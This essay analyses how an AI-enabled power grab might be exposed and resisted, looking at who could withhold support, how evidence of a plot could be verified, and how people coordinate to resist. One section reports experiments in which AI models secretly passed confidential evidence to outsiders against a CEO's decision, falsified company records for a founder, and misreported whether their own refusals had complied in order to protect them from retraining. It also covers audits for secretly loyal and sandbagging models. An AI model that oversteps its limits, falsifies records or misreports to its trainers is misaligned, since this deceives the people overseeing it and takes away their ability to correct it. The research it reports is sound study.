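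An electricity company could act fastest, because a data centre without outside power can run only as long as its batteries and generators last. But American utilities generally have a legal duty to serve paying customers, so most would probably wait for an official order before cutting power. Some operators now have gas turbines on site, so they depend on a gas pipeline instead of the grid.

### Customers and investors

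Customers can leave more easily than anyone else on the list. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 per cent of it from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of the company's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Losing customers would hurt Anthropic's income long before it hurt its research. In those six months the company spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. If every customer left, the machines doing research would keep running, and the company could use the machines that had served customers for research too.

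Plotters who needed only a few more months would not run out of money first, though the bills would become a problem later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion in hand. Compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate its cash would pay for nearly six years. But Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, according to Kahn, and owes much of it even if its customers use little. Estimates of its total commitments run from $542 billion to about $800 billion, depending on what the analyst includes. These commitments will push costs well above the second-quarter rate, so the cash would run out sooner than six years.

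Investors have less power over the company than customers do, because it already has their money and doesn't lose it when they sell their shares to somebody else. Outside shareholders also couldn't simply vote the leaders out. The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, while an independent trust elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. After a disclosure about the founders, the employees might therefore decide whether the founders stay in charge.

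### Engineers, and the OpenAI crisis of 2023

Engineers are likely to learn of a plot before anyone else outside it. Many could find another job within days, and an AI company that lost most of them at once would struggle to improve its models or even keep them running. The threat of quitting gives them leverage, but they may use it to help the leader.

For example, on 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear legal authority because a non-profit controlled the business and investors had no vote. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless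 the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman. Altman was reinstated after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Engineers, an investor and a cloud supplier all showed that they could withdraw something OpenAI needed, and they used that threat against the people trying to hold its leader to account. Staff had a financial reason as well as a personal one, because the crisis put at risk an upcoming sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

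The episode is a poor test of exposure because the board exposed very little. It accused Altman of a lack of candour without publishing evidence or giving an example, and nobody had accused him of planning to seize power. Staff might well have acted differently if they had seen proof of a coup plot. But an investigator can't assume that essential supporters will turn against a leader once they hear an accusation. They may like the leader, own shares whose value depends on the leader, or distrust the accuser more than the leader.

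Automation would weaken employees' leverage in such a dispute, whichever side they took. If AI had been doing the work of OpenAI's engineers in 2023, the board could have ignored the staff's letter threatening to quit, and a chief executive whose staff had turned against him could have ignored a similar one. The outcome would have depended on whose instructions the AI followed.

### Officials, and the export-control order of June 2026

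On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* dates the suspension to the evening of 12 June, while Chatham House dates it to 13 June.

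On 26 June the government allowed a group of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and the letter quoted by Tech Policy Press also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and the models became available again on 1 July.

An official could therefore take a leading AI product away from its users in about a day. Anthropic complied even though it disagreed with the order. The government acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do. The reports came from inside one of Anthropic's main suppliers and investors, so the problem came out despite that company's financial stake.

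The legal basis was weaker than the speed suggests. Earlier that month the president had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model. The White House had no specific authority to insist when it earlier asked Anthropic to limit access to a Mythos model, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that the company could in theory have refused. A company hiding a plot would have strong reason to challenge the government's authority in court.

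The order also left Anthropic with its trained models and its chips, and its American staff could presumably go on using both models internally. Such an order would badly hurt a fraudulent company by cutting off its customers. But it could help plotters who relied on exclusive access to the best AI, because everyone else would lose the model. To stop them, officials would have to secure the weights, control the data centres or replace the people giving the instructions. All of these take longer than sending a letter, and they may require force.

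### Soldiers

A company head who tries to seize a state has to overcome its soldiers or control the machines that have replaced them. A head of state needs soldiers to obey. In both cases, the question is how many people an army still needs to fight.

An AI-backed power grab still needs the cooperation of a great many people. The United States military had about 1.3 million people on active duty in 2025. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds. Under the pressure of war, Ukraine has gone further than most countries in using machines to fight. In December 2024 one of its brigades reported an assault near the village of Lyptsi that used only ground robots and drones. But people still steered those machines from a distance, others repaired, armed and transported them, and any of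 these people could have refused.

Overall numbers can mislead, though, because a few automated units near the capital could carry out a coup while everyone else waited for orders. So an investigator should ask which units could reach the government's buildings, who has to approve their use of force, and whether one person could change that rule. In the United States, a 2023 Pentagon directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon's leaders could rewrite it.

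### How the list changes with the plotter

The same supporter may be able to stop one plotter and be powerless against another.

| Supporter | Company head | Head of state | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Can refuse until AI does their work | Can refuse at one company, though another may accept | Can refuse, though secrecy laws may silence them |
| Chip makers | Can withhold new chips | Foreign firms can refuse more safely than domestic ones | Foreign firms can refuse more safely than domestic ones |
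| Cloud and power suppliers | Can switch off what they own | Face government orders to continue | Face government orders to continue |
| Investors and customers | Can cut the company's income | Have little hold, because taxes pay for the army | Have little hold if the state pays the company |
| Officials | Can send inspectors, police and troops | Can refuse, but the leader may dismiss them | May be taking part |
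| Soldiers | Have every reason to defend the state | Can refuse until machines replace them | Can refuse until machines replace them |

A company head has more potential opponents than any other kind of plotter. The state can act against the company even if its suppliers and staff remain loyal, so early disclosure has the best chance of working against a company head.

The state's power over AI companies offers no protection against a plot led by the head of state. The official who signed the June order worked for the president, so a whistleblower who took evidence of a presidential plot to the official's department would be asking the plotter's subordinates to act against him. The president could also use the same powers against a company that refused to help.

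A dispute earlier in 2026 shows what such pressure can look like, although it was not a power grab. Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a first for an American company according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The digital-rights group EFF reported that the sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not blocked them with a preliminary injunction.

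Anthropic refused, and a court protected it while the case continued. Both are obstacles to a head of state who needs a developer's help. But the refusal covered only one company's models, and a government can look for a more willing developer. The injunction worked because the executive obeyed it. An investigator should therefore give most weight to people whom the head of state can neither dismiss nor easily replace, such as soldiers, judges whom the police will obey, and foreign suppliers.

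If a company and a head of state act together, the foreign suppliers may be the only ones left with both the power and the freedom to refuse. TSMC and ASML are outside the United States, so an American government could not simply order them to keep supplying. But it could retaliate, for example by stopping production at ASML, which makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Neither supplier could take back the chips already in American data centres.

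### The argument that AI will remove the need for people

All of these obstacles exist because plotters need people, and an AI workforce could end that need. Rose Hadshar of Forethought told 80,000 Hours that even ordinary people have some leverage because they can withhold their labour, which is valuable and can't be confiscated. If AI can do every job, they lose that leverage.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable and efficient as a human brain, each working around the clock. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. If AI and robots could do the employees' work, a disclosure might persuade every employee to leave without slowing the plot.

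The plotters might be easier to stop if their rivals had comparable AI. In June 2026, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's claim that other models could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5, according to Atlantic Council. But public models may be a poor guide to what companies keep for themselves. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If one company succeeded well before the others, its rivals might no longer have comparable AI. The rivals would also have to be willing to help, and the army or police would have to be able to use their systems before the plotters struck. An investigator would therefore want to know how far the plotters' best internal model is ahead of the best one their opponents could actually use.

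Another reply is that AI depends on a physical supply chain full of people. A working data centre needs miners, chemical firms, chip factories, shipping companies and electricians, and robots cannot yet replace most of them. Hadshar accepts that shortages of compute could slow the growth of an AI workforce. This reply is convincing about the long run, since a ruler who could not get new chips or repair the grid would eventually be in trouble. It is less convincing about the coup itself, because the plotters may already have what they need for it. Afterwards they could threaten the workers they still needed or pay them well.

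### AI workers that refuse

The remaining reply is that AI workers might not cooperate either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, defied a simulated chief executive. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 assist a safety team in a fictional Anthropic and told it to do the right thing even when that was hard. The company was about to announce that a new model could resist 150 examples designed to coax it into misbehaving, but Claude found an older test in which the model had given in after 15.

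The assistant raised the problem with the team and then with the chief executive, who said he had seen the files and was confident in the result. The assistant accepted his decision. After the new model launched, the person in charge of the tests resigned and the old results disappeared. The assistant tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave a junior employee the evidence, set out ways to get it to outsiders and helped her word a question, which she posted to researchers at other companies. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) revealed that the simulated chief executive was a fictional version of Dario Amodei.

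This is roughly what we would want AI workers inside a plot to do, but it was rare. The researchers ran a version of the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. The models themselves sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of the 260 runs, and Opus 4.5 never did. That count leaves out cases where a model helped a person do it, so it may understate the behaviour. But the researchers were deliberately looking for situations that would produce it. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that such a scenario can be set up to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic may have an incentive to make its models look dangerous.

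Other experiments by the same researchers found much more obedience from some models, and a plotter would choose one of those. In one experiment, a company founder asked an AI agent to help hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 falsified or altered company records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

A plotter could also retrain a model that refused, though this might be harder than it sounds because developers increasingly use AI to grade the examples from which other AI learns. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction, for example to help maintain a system for watching citizens, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the researchers said that answering no would help train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models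 wrongly answered yes in 62 to 86 per cent of cases, in effect protecting the refusals. But four models from other companies did so in only 1 to 14 per cent of cases, and a stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude models' rate to between 7 and 23 per cent, partly because some declined to answer. A plotter could therefore overcome most of this resistance with clearer instructions or a different grader.

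Developers have mixed feelings about such behaviour. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, called the whistleblowing case "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical. Under their published rules, both Claude and OpenAI's models should decline harmful work openly rather than act against their users in secret. A model that followed those rules might refuse to help with a coup but would not expose it. It also might not recognise the early steps of a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the AI that replaces a company's senior engineers follows any legal instruction, which could include building secret loyalties into later models.

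AI workers belong on the list of essential supporters only if there is evidence about the exact model the plotters are using, after any retraining. Tests of the public version are not enough, because a company head can have a more obedient version made for internal use.

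## Judging whether people would believe a disclosure and act on it together

People who could stop a power grab won't act until they believe one is under way. Even then, a soldier or supplier who expects everyone else to carry on as usual may do the same, because refusing alone is dangerous and probably useless.

### What could prove a plan

A plan to seize power is harder to verify than a false blood test or emissions figure because it concerns what people intend to do, not something that has already happened. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat a blood test or emissions measurement, as California's regulators did with Volkswagen's recalled cars, but no instrument measures intentions. The plotters can also truthfully say that they have not harmed anyone yet. Criminal law addresses this by making it an offence to agree to commit a crime, usually once somebody has taken a step towards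 carrying out the agreement. Whoever discloses a plot therefore needs evidence of an agreement or of such a step.

A plot that relies on AI might leave plenty of evidence, since much of the work would happen on computers that record what people ask them to do.

| Evidence | What it could show | What the plotters could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Written orders | A named person asked for a secret loyalty or an illegal operation | The document is forged, or the order was for a safety experiment |
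| Usage logs | Who used the strongest models, and what for | The work was defensive research |
| Training records | Somebody taught a model to favour one person | The model was for research and would never leave the laboratory |
| An audit of the model | Whom a working system would obey | Somebody else planted the loyalty |

The excuse about a safety experiment is plausible because researchers do build models with secret loyalties to learn how to detect them. A leaked order to train such a model would prove little unless other evidence showed that the company meant to deploy it. A secretly loyal model inside an army's command system would be much harder to explain. Even then, investigators would have to show who put the loyalty there, since a rival trying to ruin a chief executive could in principle have planted it.

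Logs become more useful when outsiders can compare them with an earlier promise. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies regularly report how they use their own models. The reports would cover roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, which tasks the models do, how long the models work without human direction, and which uses the company prohibits. Companies would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or auditors. If a company had reported that it bans using its best model for military planning, a log of the chief executive using it that way would need little interpretation. California law and the European Union's code of practice already require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what information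 about it companies should disclose.

### Searching a model for a hidden loyalty

An audit comes closest to repeating a measurement, because a second team can run the same tests on a stored copy of the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

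In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to it. The investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, but the tool hardly helped on the most difficult ones.

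An investigator looking for leads can work with ten guesses, but a whistleblower making a public accusation has to choose one. If the whistleblower published all ten, the plotters could disprove the wrong ones and use them to discredit the rest. The investigator in these tests was one of Anthropic's smaller 2025 models, though, and a stronger model might do better.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models secretly loyal to one politician. Outside testing mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data caught it. The most useful evidence is therefore likely to be inside the company, where only an insider or an official with legal powers can reach it.

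None of this research gives a reliable probability of catching a real plot. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that deliberately perform worse than they can, and concludes that humans still detect this behaviour better than automated auditors do. But the search involved only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. Plotters would therefore be publishing weak evidence if they presented an audit that found nothing as proof of their innocence, as they would be likely to do.

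### How much proof is enough

American courts require probable cause for a search, proof that a claim is more likely true than not in most civil cases, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction. A supplier or an army officer who reads about a plot has no such standard. They have to weigh the risk of acting on a false report against the risk of ignoring a true one, and how much evidence they need depends on how much each mistake would hurt them.

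Suppose that a cloud company would suffer a loss C if it cut off an innocent customer, and a loss L if it kept serving a customer who went on to seize power. Let p be the probability that the disclosure is true, and suppose that cutting off the customer would stop the plot. The company does better by cutting off the customer when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If a company would find the coup nine times as bad as a wrongful cut-off, it should act once it thinks the disclosure is more than 10 per cent likely to be true. If the two would be equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. A company that owns part of the plotters' business and expects good treatment from the new rulers might think the coup only a quarter as bad as a wrongful cut-off, and so want to be more than 80 per cent sure. The country would want the company to act on much weaker evidence, because the company bears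 only part of the country's loss.

People need less evidence to agree to a temporary measure, because a mistake would do less harm. A supplier that would not cancel a contract over a leaked memo might agree to suspend it for a week while auditors examined the model.

Official confirmation can raise p quickly, as the federal inspection of Theranos did for Walgreens. For an AI plot, the nearest equivalent would be a finding by a government laboratory with access to the model and its training data. Such a finding works well against a company head. If the head of state is involved, people would have good reason to distrust a domestic laboratory that cleared the model, and a foreign one would probably not get access.

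### When the accused call it a fake

Plotters can also attack the evidence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how much politicians gain by dismissing a true report as misinformation. They ran five online experiments between 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a real story about one of four politicians, two from each party, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants then saw a reply the researchers had written for the politician. In one version the politician claimed that nobody can know what is true when so much is fake, and in another blamed opponents for spreading lies.

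Both false denials worked against written reports. Compared with saying nothing, they raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that tested text and video side by side. In the earlier experiment, 44 per cent of people who read a story without any reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read either false denial. False denials also earned more support than an apology.

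Politicians' false claims that a real scandal was fake mostly failed when people had seen it on video. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support for the politician by 0.14 standard deviations even among people who had watched the politician speak. By then only 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos, compared with 22 per cent in early 2021. Schiff and colleagues could not say whether the difference came from growing awareness of deepfakes or from increased partisanship after the recent midterm elections. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) still describe the earlier evidence on video as inconclusive. Fake video has also become much better since 2022, so it would be unwise to count on people believing a recording just because they can see it.

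People have reason to hesitate before believing a disclosure. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed invented scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice to 2,085 people. Fake videos did substantial harm to reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact checks reduced the harm. An opponent could use the same technique to invent a coup plot, so people need some way to establish where a true recording came from. A second witness or a matching record from a supplier that the plotters do not control would help.

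The false denials raised support without consistently making people doubt the story, which suggests that better proof would solve only part of the problem. Some supporters apparently wanted a reason to stay loyal more than they wanted information, and the denial gave them that reason. The scandals involved only embarrassing remarks, though, and people might demand a better answer from somebody accused of planning a coup.

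### Believing the disclosure and staying loyal

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, studied how people vote when they have no doubt about what a politician has done. In 2018 they asked 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature, and collected 21,604 choices. The candidates differed in party, policies and personal background. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as that the governor should ignore court rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. Most respondents had correctly identified earlier in the study which practices were undemocratic.

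Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's average share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. But many of the invented contests were unrealistic. Some paired two candidates from the same party, for example, or gave a Republican left-wing policies. In contests that resembled real elections, the loss was only 3.5 percentage points. In contests between the parties, about 13 per cent of participants who would otherwise have chosen their own party's candidate switched to the other party's because their candidate took an undemocratic position. Participants punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or underpaying their taxes than for undemocratic positions.

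A real election produced a similar result. In 2017, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate for Congress in Montana, assaulted a reporter the evening before the election. Many people had already voted by absentee ballot, so Graham and Svolik could compare the change in absentee votes since the previous election with the change in election-day votes. Only politically moderate districts turned against Gianforte after the assault, and he won by about six points.

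Later work mostly supports these findings but shows that the response depends on the audience. Scoggins (2022) combined the results of many such experiments in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* On average, people reliably punish undemocratic behaviour, but Scoggins warns that this average hides an important group of contests. *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* found that Polish voters with a strong commitment to liberal democracy punished even their own party's candidates, while those with weaker commitments were more tolerant. In an experiment described in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization*, voters stayed with a candidate who proposed a clearly undemocratic measure because they relied on the party to correct it.

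People can also respond without changing sides. In *Voting Against Autocracy*, Svolik (2023) separates voters who switch to another candidate from those who stay at home in disgust and those who turn out because they are angry. His evidence includes Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election, which the opposition won by about 13,000 votes. The electoral board annulled the result, and the opposition won the rerun by about 800,000. Annulling a result that everyone had seen was blatant, and it produced a far larger reaction than the survey experiments would suggest.

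Survey answers can overstate what people do. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) compared two kinds of experiment on whether voters punish corrupt politicians. In surveys with imaginary candidates, corruption reduced a candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points. When researchers gave voters information about corruption before real elections, the average effect was zero. Some voters may never have read the information, and some survey respondents probably gave the answer that sounded respectable.

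A soldier who refuses an order may go to prison, while a voter casting a secret ballot risks almost nothing, which is a reason to expect fewer people to act against a power grab than these studies suggest. But sending troops into a parliament is a much plainer violation than most of the positions in the surveys, and it might move people who would tolerate a biased electoral map. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, but they do show that an investigator should not assume that people who believe a disclosure will desert their own side. Even 13 per cent could be enough if it included the right officers and they acted together.

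### Why a broadcast differs from a widespread suspicion

Suppose ten colonels receive an illegal order, and each would refuse it if at least six of the others did too. A whistleblower secretly sends each of them proof of the plot. All ten now know the truth, but no colonel knows whether the others received anything, so each may still obey. If the whistleblower instead sends one message to all ten with the addresses visible, each colonel can see who received it but may wonder whether the others have read it. If the proof appears on television while all ten are sitting in the same room, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

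A suspicion can be almost universal and still have little effect. Nearly everyone may privately think that the president is planning a coup but believe that most other people trust him. Broadcasting the evidence, as Peru's television channels did with a bribery video in 2000, informs viewers about the scandal and also lets them know that many other people have seen the same evidence.

Michael Chwe, a political scientist, developed this idea in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argued that public ceremonies help people act together because everyone present can see that everyone else is watching. He used the same idea to explain why companies pay so much to advertise during the Super Bowl, particularly when they sell products that people want only if others have them too.

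Common knowledge of an act is not enough for people to resist it together if they disagree about whether it was wrong. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) describes a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. He can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other, and the victims cannot stop him alone. If both groups resist whenever he robs either of them, he falls, so he has a reason to leave both alone. But to do this, they must agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. Weingast thought one use of a constitution was to set limits that both groups can recognise.

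This makes some disclosures more useful than others. Evidence that a president plans to cancel an election shows an attack on a rule nearly everybody knows. Evidence that he has put military robots under his personal command may only start an argument, and a long argument gives people time to divide along party lines.

Plotters could also prevent common knowledge without suppressing the story. If AI systems choose what news each person sees, whoever controls those systems could show the evidence to only some people. Those who saw it would not know how many others had.

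### What soldiers expect other soldiers to do

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, applied this reasoning to coups in *Seizing Power* (2014). He argued that coups are better understood as coordination games than as battles, which the better-armed side wins, or elections among officers, which the more popular side wins. In a coordination game, according to a definition that Good Authority quotes, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". An officer in a coup therefore tries to guess which side the rest of the army will join, and then joins it.

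Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. Most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice of side, according to military historian Danny Orbach's review of Singh's book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive. This helps explain why coups usually involve little bloodshed. Officers were unwilling to sacrifice their men for a lost cause, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

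On this account, plotters seize radio stations to make officers expect the coup to succeed. Their broadcast should claim that they have already won and that the army is with them, because officers who believe this will support them and make it true. The same method can defeat a coup. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than their opponents around Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were weak and that their troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey them, called off their attack on the parliament building and soon gave up.

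Orbach accepts much of this but thinks that Singh gives beliefs and civilians too little weight. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and several coups elsewhere went differently:

- In Germany in July 1944, officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. Their assurances that the army was with them stopped working once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, because both sides thought that soldiers would not turn against him while he lived.
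- In Japan in February 1936, the emperor ordered the army to put down a revolt by junior officers. Even generals who sympathised with the rebels could not go against him.
- In Turkey in July 2016, rebels took over a major television station and broadcast their message. President Erdoğan answered through a mobile phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed.

Beth Rabinowitz, who reviewed the book for The Strategy Bridge, adds that the causation may run the other way. Plotters may find it easier to reach a microphone and sound convincing when the army already considers the government illegitimate. In one of Singh's cases, Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the message and still lost because loyal officers arrested them.

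The evidence shows that expectations matter, but a false broadcast cannot create them from nothing. A disclosure about an AI-backed coup would have to tell soldiers more than that the coup is illegal, because they would also want to know which units are refusing to join it.

#### Who counts in a coup

Some people's choices affect the outcome much more than others'. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) identifies 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Attempts by senior officers who already belonged to the political elite were much more likely to succeed than attempts by lower-ranking officers. Senior officers can call other commanders, and junior officers expect to obey them.

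*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person's weight in a coup comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power. A huge crowd without these has no more weight than a small one. If the model is right, a disclosure that convinces ten million civilians but no officers will not affect a coup while it is happening.

Turkey doesn't fit that view well, since civilians helped stop the tanks. They could do this because the crews were reluctant to run them over. A crowd around an automated vehicle would have no crew to persuade, so Capozza's assumption may describe an automated coup better than past coups.

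The model also includes the fear of a purge. Officers who expect the winners to punish everyone who hesitated will hurry to join the side they think is winning. This can help plotters whom officers fear, but if the plotters seem too vindictive, officers see no benefit in joining them. Exposure could start a rush to join the plotters or to oppose them, depending on whether it made them look unstoppable or weak.

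About 48 per cent of coup attempts succeeded in the data from Albrecht and colleagues. Capozza argues that plotters act when their chances seem good enough to justify the danger, so this rate largely reflects how much risk they accept. It is a poor guide to the chances of plotters with different weapons and fears.

### A simple model of resistance

Economists have a standard game for studying when people will resist together. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a version of it to analyse coups. The players are usually citizens who might overthrow a government. For an exposed power grab, the "regime" is the group trying to take or keep power, and the players are the people whose cooperation it might need.

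Let A be the share of those people who resist, and let θ (theta) be the group's strength. The group falls if A is at least θ. For example, a group with θ = 0.5 falls if at least half of the people resist. The group falls even if nobody resists when θ is zero or less, and it survives even if everybody resists when θ is above 1.

When θ is between 0 and 1, the result depends on what people expect of one another. Each person who resists loses c, which is between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the resistance succeeds. Someone who does not resist loses and gains nothing. If everyone knows θ exactly and expects everyone else to resist, each person gains a net 1 − c by joining in. If everyone expects the others to stay at home, anyone who resists alone loses c. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so the game has two possible outcomes, and the model does not determine which one occurs.

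#### Finding the cutoff

The game has a single equilibrium if each person has a private estimate of θ that is very accurate but slightly wrong. People whose estimates fall below a threshold think the group is weak and resist, while people with higher estimates stay at home. A person whose estimate is exactly at the threshold believes the resistance will succeed with probability P, so their expected gain from resisting is P − c. That person must be indifferent between resisting and staying at home, so P = c.

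P also depends on how many others resist, which means how many have lower estimates. The person on the line has no idea how their own estimate ranks. They may be among the most optimistic people or among the most pessimistic, so they treat every value of A between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Call the greatest strength at which the group still falls θ*. The resistance succeeds if A is at least θ*, and the probability of that is 1 − θ*. Therefore

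1 − θ* = c, which gives θ* = 1 − c.

Almost everyone resists if the group's strength is at or below θ*, and the group falls. If its strength is above θ*, almost nobody resists, even though the group might have fallen if everyone had. Baker and colleagues reach the same result with slightly different payoffs. In their game, a participant gains b from success and loses k from failure, so the cutoff is b / (b + k), which equals 1 − c when b = 1 − c and k = c.

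When resisting costs 0.3, the cutoff is 0.7. When it costs 0.6, the cutoff is 0.4. For groups of three different strengths, this gives:

| Strength of the group (θ) | Cost of resisting 0.3 (cutoff 0.7) | Cost of resisting 0.6 (cutoff 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | Survives |
| 0.8 | Survives, though it would fall if 80 per cent resisted | Survives, though it would fall if 80 per cent resisted |
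| 1.2 | Survives whatever people do | Survives whatever people do |

#### What AI and exposure change

Surveillance raises c, the expected harm from resisting, because a person who refuses or organises others is more likely to be punished. If AI monitoring raises c from 0.3 to 0.6, a group of strength 0.5 that would have fallen now survives, even though nobody has become more loyal to it.

AI that replaces supporters raises θ. If a group falls when half of its guards refuse to work, θ is 0.5. If robots take over some of the work and the group can manage with just over a fifth of its guards, θ rises to 0.8. Once robots can do all the work, the group would survive even if every guard refused, so θ is above 1. In the game's terms, the group has then passed the point of independence.

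Before that point, exposure can also help by convincing people that the group is worse than they thought, which makes stopping it more valuable. If success is worth 2 instead of 1, the person on the line is indifferent when 2P = c, and the cutoff becomes 1 − c/2. With a cost of 0.6, the cutoff rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the group of strength 0.5 now falls. Lowering the cost of resistance from 0.6 to 0.3 would have the same effect, so legal protection for people who refuse orders can matter as much as better evidence. Resisting also becomes safer as more people join. When OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023, each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign.

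A broadcast can also make the group's weakness common knowledge, which can remove the single cutoff. That cutoff appears only if people's private information is precise enough compared with what everyone knows in common, a condition that Baker and colleagues build into their model. If television gives everyone the same reliable figure for the group's strength, the group could again either survive or fall, depending on what people expect others to do. A group of strength 0.8 that would have survived can now fall if the broadcast leads people to expect mass resistance, and a group of strength 0.5 that would have fallen when resistance cost 0.3 can now survive if people expect everyone to submit.

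### Where the model can mislead

The game treats everyone as equally important, but in practice an indispensable supplier may be able to stop the scheme alone, and the commander of a unit near the capital matters more than thousands of clerks. An investigator should therefore apply the idea to one group at a time, such as the officers of the units that could reach the parliament, and ask how many of them would have to refuse.

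It also assumes that only people who resist benefit from success. But citizens would benefit from a lawful government whether or not they had risked anything to save it, so many will be tempted to leave the danger to others. The gain of 1 must then stand for something people get only by taking part, such as self-respect, a reward or a better reputation. If people care little about these, c is high compared with the gain and the cutoff is low.

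Real people may not reason as the game requires. Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given its predictions only limited support, and that simpler accounts, in which people think a step or two ahead, often explain behaviour better. The game's predictions about which way surveillance and automation push the result are more believable than any exact cutoff.

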